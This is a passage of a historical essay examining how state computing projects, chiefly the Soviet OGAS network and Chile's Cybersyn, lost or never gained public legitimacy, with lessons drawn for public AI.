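# Why state computing projects lost public legitimacy, and what follows for public AI

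## Five state computing projects and the meaning of legitimacy

Since the 1960s, governments have used computers to plan production, collect the records of whole populations and check who is entitled to public money. Many of these systems run for decades with little notice. Five others ended in refusal, abandonment or scandal: the Soviet Union's OGAS network, Chile's Project Cybersyn, England's care.data, Australia's Robodebt and the model the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit claims.

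| Project | Country and years | Purpose | Technology | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS | Soviet Union, 1962–1982 | Plan and steer the national economy | Design for a network of some 20,000 production sites, regional centres and a hub in Moscow | The Politburo refused the network in 1970; the plan then faded |
| Cybersyn | Chile, 1971–1973 | Manage newly nationalised industries | Telex machines linked to one mainframe, forecasting software, a control room | Military coup, September 1973 |
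| care.data | England, 2013–2016 | Collect family doctors' records for planning care and for research | Monthly extraction to a national body, unless the patient objected | Suspended in February 2014, closed in 2016 |
| Robodebt | Australia, 2015–2020 | Recover overpaid welfare benefits | Matching of tax and welfare records, with automated calculation of debts | Federal Court ruling in late 2019, then closure |
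| Childcare benefits risk model | Netherlands; benefit rules from 2005, model from 2013 | Find wrong or fraudulent claims | Statistical model that scored applications | Tax authority dropped the model; the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021 |

The five reached very different stages. OGAS remained mainly a plan. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, allowed computers at the main production centres but no links between them, as Reynolds recounts in *The Soviet web* (2017). Yee's 2017 review of Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation*, published under the same title, quotes Peters's judgement that the meeting left the plan "neither fully rejected nor approved". Cybersyn got further. Its telex network worked, and the team built a prototype control room that President Salvador Allende visited, as the historian Eden Medina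 describes in *Project Cybersyn*. But the Chileans never completed the whole system, as her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) shows.

According to *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015), NHS England, the body in charge of England's health service, suspended care.data within weeks of opening a public information campaign. Only the Australian and Dutch systems handled real claims year after year. In a statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia said Robodebt had more than 500,000 victims, though his political opponents had created the scheme.

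### Legitimacy, law and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when its power is justified, whatever people believe. Explaining why a computer system collapsed in a particular year requires Weber's sense, because historians can date a change in people's beliefs but not a change in a justification. For these five cases, legitimacy therefore means that the people affected accept a body's right to do what it does, whether or not they like the result. A driver can resent a parking fine, for example, and still accept the council's right to issue it.

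The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's sense of legitimacy, arguing that legitimacy depends on whether power fits the standards people already hold, and that belief alone is not enough. His objection is especially strong for computer systems, because people often do not know how they work, or that they exist. If a benefit claimant does not complain about a scoring model she has never heard of, her silence is poor evidence that she accepts it.

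Legality is conformity with the law. A tax office acts legally when it uses a power that parliament gave it, even if most taxpayers detest that power. Weber counted legality among the sources of legitimacy, alongside tradition and the charisma of rulers, because people who trust the rule of law tend to accept what it permits. This makes legality and legitimacy easy to confuse. Carter and colleagues call care.data "perfectly lawful" but still judge that it lacked public acceptance. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt called it "neither fair nor legal", but for years the people who received its debt notices had every reason to assume that lawyers had checked them, since they came from a government department.

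A social licence is society's informal permission for an activity, which people can withhold even when the activity is legal. The usual example is a mining company that holds every permit but still faces protest and costly delay because the public does not approve of the mine. Carter and colleagues use the idea to explain care.data's trouble, and find it in two literatures. In the 1950s, the sociologist Everett Hughes wrote that society grants professions a licence to carry out particular activities. Later writers on business described a "social licence to operate" for firms whose neighbours expect more of them than regulators do.

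A social licence applies to an activity, while legitimacy concerns a body's right to act. A patient can therefore fully accept that the NHS may hold her records and still object when it passes them to a drug company. One drawback of the metaphor is that nobody issues a social licence, so nobody can say when it took effect, and people tend to notice it only when it is missing.

Trust is what people feel towards an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves it. A patient might trust a hospital enough to let it share her records because its nurses were kind to her. The hospital is trustworthy if it keeps those records secure and uses them only as it promised. A publicity campaign can raise trust without changing how the records are secured. Carter and colleagues report that research volunteers seldom rely on the detail of a consent form and instead take the form as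 a sign that the enterprise is sound and that someone is protecting them. They may well be right, but their trust does not guarantee it.

An automated decision is a decision affecting a person that a computer makes without human judgement in the case. For example, software might calculate a welfare debt from tax records and send the demand before any official has opened the file. Risk selection uses a score to choose which cases officials examine, but leaves the decision to them. The Dutch model scored applications for childcare benefit, and staff looked at those with high scores. The legal difference between the two is large, but it can be small in practice because an official who sees only files that a computer has marked as suspicious may begin from suspicion.

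Public AI is AI computing power, data or models that public bodies provide, own or control for public purposes. One example is Spain's Alia, which *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes as a system with public data, models and computers. The paper's definition of public AI also requires transparent governance and open access, and other writers define the term differently.

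### Whose acceptance a system needs

A state computing system needs the cooperation of officials first, because it depends on their figures, staff and budgets. Officials rarely have to refuse outright to stop it. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how computerised planning threatened the Soviet hierarchy of power and met opposition at every level of the bureaucracy. Agencies reviewed, revised and reorganised the reform until it stopped. Family doctors in England held a comparable position, because their contracts obliged them to hand over the data, but worried patients would also ask them about it.

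A ministry that blocks a network to protect its own budget is defending its share of the power to plan the economy, without denying the state's right to plan it. A project can therefore lose the bureaucracy's cooperation and still keep its legitimacy, in the sense of an accepted right to act.

The people whose data or income a system affects have the strongest claim to a say in it, but often the fewest ways to refuse. The NHS would use English patients' records unless they opted out. Australians who received a Robodebt notice had no such choice and could only pay, dispute the figure or appeal after the department had acted. The government persisted with Robodebt until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

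Politicians and courts can stop a system, but not every tribunal can. Robodebt relied on income averaging, which treats a person's yearly income as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews individual decisions, struck down the practice in numerous cases. The scheme continued anyway, and ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to a government statement in PM Transcripts, the archive of Australian prime ministers' speeches and releases. Cabinet could have stopped it years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined how concerns about its legality were set aside before it was adopted as a budget measure.

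Some people hold two of these positions at once. Vasily Garbuzov, the Soviet finance minister, ran a ministry whose cooperation OGAS needed, and he also attended the Politburo meeting that could reject it. In Reynolds's account, he used the absence of the two most powerful men in the government to push through a counterproposal that removed the network. The explanation for that decision depends on whether he is classed as an uncooperative official or a politician with a veto.

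### Planning, pooling and enforcement

OGAS and Cybersyn were systems for planning an economy, care.data pooled personal data, and Robodebt and the Dutch model were used to enforce rules against individuals. Public acceptance probably depends on different things for each of these three uses.

A planning system mostly handles figures about firms. Cybersyn's software checked production indicators from state-run factories for signs of trouble, and most Chileans had no reason to encounter it. Such a system depends first on managers sending honest figures and ministers acting on them. Citizens judge it, if at all, by what is in the shops. When the public does object, the dispute is likely to be about power. Chile's opposition, as Medina recounts, called Cybersyn a new form of government surveillance, while its British adviser, Stafford Beer, insisted that workers should control it, and better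 forecasts could not have settled that dispute.

A pooled-data system holds a patient's records but does not act on her. The likely harm to any one patient is small, the benefit goes mostly to other people, and she may never see a result, so the case for the system has to rest mainly on its purpose. care.data involved secondary use, the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. Patients had given their doctors this information to get treatment, so it matters a great deal who will see the records, who profits and whether a refusal takes effect. Carter and colleagues name reciprocity, non-exploitation and service of the public good as necessary conditions of a social licence for research, but only hope that they are sufficient.

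Enforcement takes money from people who receive a demand for a particular sum, cannot opt out and almost certainly dislike the result. The distinction between accepting a decision and liking it therefore matters more here than anywhere else. People can accept an unwelcome demand if the sum is right and the department can explain it. They also care about the burden of proof, meaning whether the department must show that the debt is real or they must show that it is not. Because their money is at stake, they tolerate little error. A forecast of steel output that misses by five per cent is a good forecast, but a department that wrongly bills one household in twenty makes 25,000 false demands in every 500,000 letters.

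The political scientists Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König start from a similar tension between the efficiency that algorithms promise in front-line decisions and the opaqueness, unfairness and hard trade-offs between values that they bring, according to the University of Kaiserslautern's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*. They propose to close the gap by involving stakeholders. This is easier for medical records, where every patient is a stakeholder from the start, than for debt collection, where few people expect to get a debt letter.

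Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish roughly between input legitimacy (whether people had a say), throughput legitimacy (whether the procedure was sound) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). Projects that pool data seem to depend mainly on input legitimacy, enforcement projects on throughput and planning projects on output. The fit is loose because real systems do more than one job. Robodebt had to match records before it could enforce anything. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, Chile's government used Cybersyn's telex network to find open roads and direct fuel and raw materials along them, which was emergency logistics more than planning.

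### What it would take to lose legitimacy

A state computing project can end badly without having lost public legitimacy. To show such a loss, a historian needs evidence that the people the project affected knew about it and at some point accepted the state's right to carry it out. The historian then needs signs that they stopped accepting it, such as opt-outs, complaints, lawsuits or votes, and evidence that this change helped to bring the project down. This last link is the easiest to assume and the hardest to prove, because public anger can follow a cancellation as well as cause one, and a government can drop an unpopular system because it costs too much. Some projects may never have been accepted at all, in which case the government has a different mistake to correct than if it had won the public's agreement and then lost it.

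## The Soviet OGAS network proposal, 1962 to 1982

In the Soviet economy, officials decided how much steel a mill made and which factories received it. A tractor plant could meet its target only if the steel, glass and tyre plants met theirs, so one wrong figure left other factories short. Reynolds describes how such errors spread up and down the chain of command and into later years. Planning also became harder as the number of products grew. If a plan covers n products, there are n(n − 1) possible links in which one product is used to make another, or about a million for 1,000 products and four million for 2,000. By 1960, three million officials were trying to keep track. According to one forecast, within 20 years meeting the growth targets would take as many officials as the country had workers.

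Factories worked around the plan by relying on *tolkachi* ("pushers"), fixers who got things done outside official channels, as Mamali (2017) recounts in a review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted computers to do the economic planners' calculations. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, and its Soviet followers saw the economy as one large system that could correct itself if information moved fast enough. Glushkov's plan was called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS from its Russian initials. Peters, in CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, describes its aim as "electronic socialism". The state would still plan the economy without market prices, but computer models would calculate in advance where supply and demand would balance.

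### A network in three tiers

*On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024), a study of declassified party archives, describes the 1964 design as a computer centre in Moscow, 200 centres in other large cities and about 20,000 local terminals at economically important sites, all exchanging data in real time over the existing telephone network. A factory would report its figures from its terminal, the regional centre would pass them to Moscow, and planners there could correct a target before the year ended. Authorised workers and managers could also consult and add to a central database. Reynolds describes mainframe computers rather than terminals at the 20,000 sites, which would have made the network much harder to build.

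He gives the cost as 20 billion roubles, with 300,000 operators and 30 years of construction, which averages about 670 million roubles a year. By comparison, the ministry responsible for instruments and control systems was due 68 million roubles of extra construction money for computer production over 1969 and 1970. Bodrova and Kalinov found that Gosplan, the state planning committee, had released 12 million of it by September 1969.

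Glushkov also proposed replacing paper money with electronic receipts, with each payment recorded in the network. Mamali cites Peters's warning that this idea had different roots from modern digital money, despite the resemblance. Marx had predicted a communist society without currency, and Glushkov thought he could provide the technology for it. He also wanted the state to keep a dossier on every worker. Under this design, OGAS would have recorded people and their spending as well as firms, giving citizens reasons to object to it that were unrelated to industrial planning.

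### The road to the Politburo

Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel who specialised in computing, had proposed a national network in 1959. His computer centres would have served the military in wartime and processed economic data in peacetime, but the military did not want to combine the two, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice. Yee reports that the first letter succeeded, but that after the second Kitov went through a show trial and lost his party membership and his post because he had bypassed his commanders.

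OGAS began with another letter to Khrushchev, in 1962, but this time the leadership took up the idea. Pivovarov (2023) gives the dates in *Из истории создания Информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС (1969-1970 гг.)*, a history of the Central Committee's own computing centre. The party and government issued a decree on computerised management in May 1963, Glushkov took charge of a working group in February 1964, and he delivered a first design within months and a fuller one in July 1966. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recollections he dictated shortly before his death in 1982, Glushkov said that Alexei Kosygin, premier from 1964, had personally requested the first design, and that the government took no decision on it. Pivovarov blames the delay on bureaucracy, weak computers and the ministries' inexperience in making their systems work together.

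The plan was revived in 1969. In April the Central Committee asked for proposals on computerised management, and a commission formed under Vladimir Kirillin, a deputy premier. Bodrova and Kalinov think that American plans for ARPANET, the research network that became the internet, sped this up. The Politburo considered the plan in the autumn of 1970.

Historians disagree about that meeting, including its date. Peters puts it on 1 October, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* reprints, while Bodrova and Kalinov date the decision to 30 September. In the version that Reynolds retells from Peters, both Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised their support, but when Glushkov arrived both were absent, supposedly at state functions elsewhere. Garbuzov, the finance minister, then won approval for computers without a network. Glushkov also heard a speech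 about a poultry farm where a machine had raised egg production by playing music when a hen laid and by switching the lights on and off. The example suited his opponents because such a machine doesn't need a national network.

The archival record is less dramatic. The Politburo backed the commission's proposals and created a directorate for computing and a research institute on management. According to Pivovarov, the leadership called for at least 1,600 automated management systems over the next five years in a decree of 8 October. In March 1971 a party congress still named OGAS as the goal, to follow once the separate systems were compatible.

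Both versions can be true. The leadership kept the network as a goal and paid for everything except the links, and Bodrova and Kalinov note that no single body had the power to coordinate the work. Officials can approve a project's purpose, remove the one part that would force them to share, and let each department spend its own portion. The project then fails without anyone having voted against it, and its supporters can keep hoping for years. Officials have the same opportunity whenever a government asks its agencies to pool computers, including for AI.

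### What the opponents stood to lose

Glushkov named the Central Statistical Administration, Gosplan and Garbuzov as the main opponents. His list warrants some caution because it comes from his own recollections, and he also believed that the CIA controlled some of the analysts whose reports had slowed the work. According to Reynolds, Glushkov also suspected sabotage when a flight he took soon after the meeting made an emergency landing.

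The institutions' motives are nonetheless fairly easy to infer. According to *Technology and Decision Making* (1980), the official name of OGAS described a system for collecting and processing information for reporting, planning and management. Reporting was the statistical administration's job. If factories sent their figures straight into a network, the administration would lose control of the numbers and might no longer need much of its staff. The finance ministry would face a bill of 20 billion roubles, and electronic receipts would move payment records into a system that someone else ran. Gosplan's planners could expect the computers to do much of their work.

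### What the ministries built instead

The Soviet Union was keen on separate computers. Between 1966 and 1970, while OGAS was on hold, ministries and other bodies created 417 automated management systems and opened 716 computing centres, by Pivovarov's count. Gerovitch, in Nautilus, compares the industrial ministries to "separate fiefdoms" that refused to share information or decisions. Each ministry built its own system, and none of the systems worked with the others.

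About 4 billion documents a year passed through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s, according to Gerovitch, the figure was about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. A manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures. Computers had made documents easy to produce, but officials still had to pass them through the same limited channels.

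Glushkov recalls in his memoir that his institute designed a standard management system for a radio plant at Kuntsevo, and that he obtained orders for 600 systems in nine ministries to follow it. Some ministries labelled their systems "Kuntsevo" and carried on as before. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really adopted the standard, at some 50 plants or more. Glushkov explained that this ministry had started late and had little of its own to give up, while the others did not want to abandon their earlier work.

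### Peters's explanation and its rivals

Peters argues that the network failed because Soviet institutions competed without rules. They were formally a hierarchy, but ministries fought over budgets and influence, and nobody could make them cooperate. He contrasts them with the American agencies and universities that built ARPANET together, and concludes that the first civilian networks came from "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists".

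The Kuntsevo orders fit this account well, but a ministry might resist replacing working software simply because of the expense. The defence ministry's reply to a request from economists in the mid-1960s is stronger evidence. The economists had asked it to open the network it was building to civilian use. According to Gerovitch in Baltic Worlds, the ministry answered that it received all the money it asked for while the economists received nothing, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any. This was a dispute over budgets, and the military's own project suggests that a network was easier to start inside one institution than between two.

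Gerovitch agrees that interests mattered, but he puts more weight on the economic reform the network was supposed to serve. Once officials had weakened that reform, the network had no clear purpose. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the reformers had relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Peters sees the ministries as blocking OGAS while fighting one another, whereas Gerovitch sees them as defending a system that suited them all. The two accounts overlap a good deal, and the surviving evidence does not clearly favour either.

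Backward technology is a more serious rival explanation for the failure of OGAS. In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use and the United States had more than 40,000, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. The president of the Academy of Sciences warned that American factories made 22 times as many machines as Soviet ones, with 65 times the computing power. Putting a computer at each of Glushkov's 20,000 sites would have taken almost 14 times as many as the country had. The Moscow institute that was meant to develop the economic side of the plan had no building of its own, so it had to install its first computer, which arrived in 1967, in a local high school. That computer was slow and unreliable, and the institute's first network connected just two machines.

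The network's design may have made matters worse. Gilbey, reviewing Peters's book for *Times Higher Education*, calls the design rigidly directed and almost the opposite of the flexible networks the West was then developing.

Nobody could have built the full OGAS with the equipment available in 1970. But a shortage of computers does not explain why the Politburo permitted computers without the connections between them. Hundreds of computing centres were already open, and a trial network linking a dozen of them was probably feasible, but the leadership did not order one.

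Cost raises a similar problem and leads to the best objection to Peters. Yee thinks OGAS failed mainly because it was a huge project tied to the reconstruction of a whole economy, whatever the character of Soviet institutions. ARPANET's builders, by contrast, wanted to share computers among research groups, and Yee calls the early network the plaything of graduate students with no specific goals. The American government never tried to run its economy through a network, so the comparison doesn't show whether American institutions would have cooperated on a project that threatened their powers. Yee also points out that Peters says nothing about Soviet computing and telecommunications in general, so it is difficult for Peters to rule out the technical explanation.

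Separate systems also offered ministries a quicker return. The minister for instruments and control systems reported in 1969 that the first ones had paid for themselves within a year and a half to two years. His ministry built many of them, so he had reason to exaggerate, but even a much slower payback would have looked attractive compared with 30 years.

Censorship explains less of OGAS's failure than one might expect. The Soviet state restricted information, and secrecy rules hampered the systems it did build, but OGAS was meant to carry official data to Moscow, and the party's leaders wanted more of that data. In January 1970, months before the Politburo meeting, the Central Committee's Secretariat ordered a secret computing centre of its own, with automatic links to regional party committees and central ministries. The leaders probably would not have ordered this network if they feared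 networks as such.

There is also a view that managers and reformers both feared what the network would expose. Managers had good reason to. Gerovitch writes that lower-level officials distorted their reports to look better, while accurate information changed hands locally "like black-market goods". A factory that hid spare steel from the planners would not have welcomed a terminal that reported its stocks. Reformers had a different worry. *Technology and Decision Making* describes OGAS as an alternative to the failed economic reforms of 1965, and economists who still wanted to give factories more freedom could see that better central control would weaken their case. Gerovitch's article *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* (2008) includes liberal economists among the groups that argued over the network. But a motive is not proof of obstruction, and the refusals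 on record come from ministries and central agencies. I would therefore

 put institutional rivalry first as the reason for the missing links, and technology and cost first as the reason why even a willing Politburo would have got far less than Glushkov had drawn.

### The missing public

There is very little evidence of what ordinary people thought about OGAS. The historians cited here rely on party archives, memoirs and the press, and none of them reports an opinion survey, a protest or a petition about the network. Bodrova and Kalinov mention one complaint from outside the leadership, but it came from specialists who wanted more computers. In a 1967 letter, young computer developers told the Central Committee that the slow adoption of computers was extremely alarming.

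*Technology and Decision Making* cites articles on the subject in the newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, the trade union paper *Trud* and the weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta*, several of them by Glushkov. This was largely a debate among experts and officials, so the articles are little evidence of what readers thought. The government first published its measures in early 1971, after it had made the main decision.

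The tone of the press is not much of a guide either. In the early 1950s Soviet papers attacked cybernetics as a "modish pseudo-science". A decade later, after the party had changed its mind, they were calling computers "machines of communism". The CIA mistook this enthusiasm for policy. In 1964 its analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre, but the institute concerned was then working in a few crowded rooms.

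Gerovitch records a joke that is slightly better evidence of popular opinion. Brezhnev asks an artificial intelligence when the country will have built communism, and it replies, "In 17 miles." A technician finds no fault in the machine, since Brezhnev had said that every five-year plan was one step towards communism. The joke mocks Brezhnev and his promises but portrays the computer rather favourably.

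Because of censorship, it is unclear whether the Soviet public accepted OGAS. But there is no sign that the public turned against it, and public pressure does not appear in any account of the 1970 decision. OGAS lost the cooperation of officials before most citizens had any contact with it. Chile's government, by contrast, began a smaller planning network in 1971 and did use it.

Soviet citizens had a role in the party's own computing centre as a source of data. In January 1970 the Secretariat assigned the centre tasks that included recording and classifying the questions working people raised in their letters to the Central Committee.

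## Chile's Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, promising to bring the country's main industries under state ownership without breaking its constitution. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. Workers had seized some factories without permission. The government appointed a manager, known as an interventor, to each firm, and the parties in Allende's coalition, Popular Unity, shared these posts equally, regardless of the talent each party had to offer. Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) reports that workers in some firms refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. National economic statistics took six months to collect.

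Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state agency in charge of the takeovers. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to the management of firms. Beer came to Santiago in November, for $500 a day, and within ten days he and a small Chilean team had a plan and Allende's approval. The president insisted that the system be decentralising, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation. It would run on one shared mainframe, whereas OGAS had called for computers or terminals at thousands of sites.

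### Four parts, unevenly finished

Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone or radio links. The previous government had bought 400 of them and left them in storage. The team installed them in nationalised firms, and sometimes offered managers a free telex to win them over. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* describes regulation in real time, but each firm sent its figures only once a day, and staff in Santiago had to keep reminding managers to send them. Even so, Cybernet was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

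Cyberstride was the software that checked the figures. The consultants Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version in London, which produced its first printout in March 1972, and the permanent version followed in November. Progress was slow because the programmers had to adjust the software to each series of figures separately, and in May 1972 it took them a week to do eight. The first mainframe also had a queue of more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. By July the temporary version was routinely handling 30 indicators.

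The economic simulator, Checo, was meant to let ministers test policies on a model of the economy before adopting them. By September 1972 it had sub-models of national income, inflation and foreign exchange, and could simulate years ahead. Nobody on the team was keen to rely on the results, partly because the official statistics behind them were out of date. Beer wanted to use daily factory data instead, but the project never reached that stage.

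The operations room was a hexagon ten metres across, with seven chairs facing inwards and screens on the walls. Buttons in the arms of the chairs called up any of 1,200 slides. Two screens meant to show warnings had to be changed by hand because there was no money for the electronics. The room reached experimental working order on 10 January 1973 but never went into service, yet it is now the best-known image of Cybersyn.

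It is also unclear how many firms took part. Medina, citing Allende's message to Congress in May 1973, gives 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or more than 100 firms, which brought in half of the sector's revenue. Beer claims that Cybersyn included about 400 enterprises and some 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy" by the previous autumn. He may have counted every firm that could send a telex, and the government only those whose production the software tracked. Allende's government had no reason to understate its success, so the lower figure is safer.

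### Beer's indices

Beer wanted one set of measures that would work for a steel mill, a cannery and a ministry alike. He asked for three numbers about any activity. The actual figure is what a factory produces now. Its capability is what it could produce with its present means, and its potentiality is what it could produce if someone invested in it. Three ratios follow:

- productivity = actual ÷ capability
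- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- performance = actual ÷ potentiality, which equals productivity × latency

Suppose a factory makes 80 units a day, could make 100 with its current machines and workers, and could make 125 with investment. Its productivity is 80/100, or 0.80, its latency is 100/125, also 0.80, and its performance is 80/125, or 0.64. A second factory also makes 80 units and could reach 125 with investment, but its old machines can't make more than 80. Its performance is also 0.64, but its productivity is 1.00 and its latency is 0.64. Better management can raise output at the first factory, but urging people to work harder at the second won't help, because it needs new machines.

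Because the ratios had no units, one program could check them all. The team tracked stocks of raw materials and finished goods, likely bottlenecks, and the share of employees absent, which Beer used as a rough measure of "social unease". Beer reports ten or a dozen indices per plant, while Medina reports about five critical variables. A factory could also add its own index for the software to track without telling anyone what the index measured.

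Capability and potentiality are estimates, however, and the result depends heavily on them. If an engineer puts the first factory's capability at 90 instead of 100, its productivity rises from 0.80 to 0.89 even though its output is unchanged. Whoever sets these values largely decides which factories look badly run. Beer told the teams to agree on the values with each factory's management, by which he usually meant a workers' committee.

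### How an alert moved up

Each day Cyberstride checked whether a new figure was plausible, given the earlier ones, and calculated the indices. It then tested whether any change was significant. The method for this was very new and came from a journal article by two British statisticians, Harrison and Stevens. Beer stayed up all night reading the article, and the next day he and the London programmers replaced their own mathematics with its method.

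The method compares several explanations for a change. For example, a factory's productivity might stay close to 0.80 for weeks and then fall to 0.70. If it is back at 0.80 the next day, the fall was probably a passing error. If it stays at 0.70, the level has shifted, perhaps because a machine has broken. If it continues to 0.66 and 0.62, productivity is in decline, and the forecast should fall too. The program gave each explanation a probability and revised it as new figures came in. It also became more sensitive once a change looked likely. It discarded ordinary variation so that managers would see only what needed attention.

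Under the design, a warning at first went only to the interventor of the firm concerned, who had a set time to correct the problem. If he failed, the warning went to the committee for his sector, such as textiles, and from there to CORFO's managers and, in principle, to the minister. Beer called a warning that moved up this way an algedonic signal, after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If the limit for a cotton shortage was five days, the committee would not be told about a mill that found cotton on the fourth.

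The time limit therefore determined how free a factory was. The software would report only serious trouble to Santiago if the limit was several weeks, but would report every problem immediately if it was zero. Beer wrote that at this point the system "could become oppressive". His safeguard was that the people in the factory should agree the limit for each index.

### The October 1972 strike

Truck owners stopped work in October 1972, fearing that the government would nationalise transport. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and food and petrol ran short. Flores set up an emergency centre beside the telex room, with eight sections for areas such as transport and food, and similar centres in the regions. About 2,000 messages arrived each day. Two of Beer's colleagues organised the sorting so that officials saw urgent messages at once and used the rest to build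 up a picture of conditions across the country.

The response used telex machines and people who knew how to organise information. The operations room was not ready, and neither Medina nor Beer says the forecasting software played any part.

The claim that the network saved the government rests mostly on the word of insiders. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers, but he told Medina this in a 2003 interview, more than 30 years later. Beer reports that a senior minister, whom he does not name, said the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without these tools. In a letter from November 1972, Herman Schwember, a member of the team, wrote that the team's influence and power had grown beyond anything it had imagined. The letter is firmer evidence because it dates from the time, but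 it is evidence of the team's rising standing rather than of how much food the trucks delivered.

Besides using the network, Allende declared a state of emergency, appointed a military governor in Santiago, and took three senior officers into his cabinet after the strike. Nobody has worked out how much the loyal trucks would have delivered if officials had used ordinary telephones instead. The network very probably helped the government find trucks and open roads, and the strikers' opponents were right to value it, but we can only guess whether the government would have fallen without it.

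New Socialist, a British left-wing outlet, goes further and credits Cybersyn with defeating both this strike and a second one in August 1973. It reports, without giving a source, that the government kept food supplies at 50 to 70 per cent of normal with 10 to 30 per cent of trucks running. Medina is more cautious about the second strike. The telex network again showed which trucks and roads were available but could not stop attacks on the vehicles that kept running, and 20 people had died by the middle of August.

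The network's routine use is better documented. After the October strike, CORFO sent the presidential palace a daily report with charts of production, transport and points of crisis, based on data a few days old. One of these reports, dated 3 September 1973, survives in a private collection. But prompt information did not give the government the means to act on it. Flores, who became economics minister after the strike, concluded that Cybersyn could do little about inflation, the black market or the falling price of copper, and drew back from the project. Beer concluded the opposite, and in December 1972 proposed extending cybernetic management from production to distribution and consumption.

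### "Chile run by computer"

The team kept quiet about its work until 1973 but did not formally make it secret. Beer gave up his government office because his presence attracted attention, and spent 1972 working from Santiago's biggest hotel. He expected hostile coverage from the Chilean press, most of which the opposition controlled, so Flores planned for Beer to present Cybersyn in a lecture in Brighton on 14 February 1973 while the government announced it in Santiago.

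The story came out five weeks too early, on 7 January, when the British newspaper *The Observer* published an article headlined "Chile run by computer". The paper got the story from an underground newsletter, which had picked it up from a talk Beer gave to a political group in London. Beer notes drily that the operations room was not "running the Chilean economy". Three days after the article appeared, he was there trying to fix a screen that would not animate.

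Newspapers in Colombia, Argentina and Chile repeated and embellished the story. Beer urged the government to hold a press presentation at once and show the room on television. Others objected that the room would then need 20 armed guards against sabotage. Ministers and advisers made decisions and reversed them daily for a week, and the government announced nothing. None of the 20 journalists invited to Brighton came.

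Opponents therefore gave many Chileans their first account of Cybersyn. Later in January the centrist magazine *Ercilla* ran an article whose title translates as "Mr Beer's Big Brother". In February the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that Popular Unity had a secret plan and was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised and abusive to the population. Herb Grosch, an American computing specialist who had once advised Chile's previous government, called the concept "beastly" in a letter to *New Scientist*, but added that he did not believe Beer's team could have built such a system in a few months.

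These articles are weak evidence of what the Chilean public thought. Medina records that the United States was funding opposition-owned media in Chile. In early 1973, such papers would probably have attacked any government project of this size. But the government's silence made the project easier to attack. Readers who learned from a magazine that officials had been connecting factories to a computer for a year, and then heard no explanation from the government, could reasonably suspect the worst.

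The charge of spying on individuals fits the factory system poorly, since a dozen numbers a day from a textile mill show how many people were absent but not who they were. In a side project that looked more sinister, Beer wanted to give citizens a dial for showing their pleasure or displeasure while politicians spoke on television, with the total displayed in the studio. Medina describes a plan to put these dials in a representative sample of homes. Beer meant them as a way for people to answer back, and only the total would have been visible, but a hostile editor could have presented them as government instruments in the living room. The team tried ten dials on about 15 friends, who soon learned to rig the result.

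Admirers also misread the project, evidently thinking that they could have the technology without the politics. Members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to Beer praising the design apart from its workers' participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar.

### Autonomy on paper and in the factories

Beer answered the charge of central control by pointing to the system's design, in which each level of management would receive only its own reports and a warning would stay in the factory until the time limit ran out. The data went to Santiago because the computers were there. He would have preferred to give every factory a small computer, but Chile could not afford them. In a lecture in February 1973 he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

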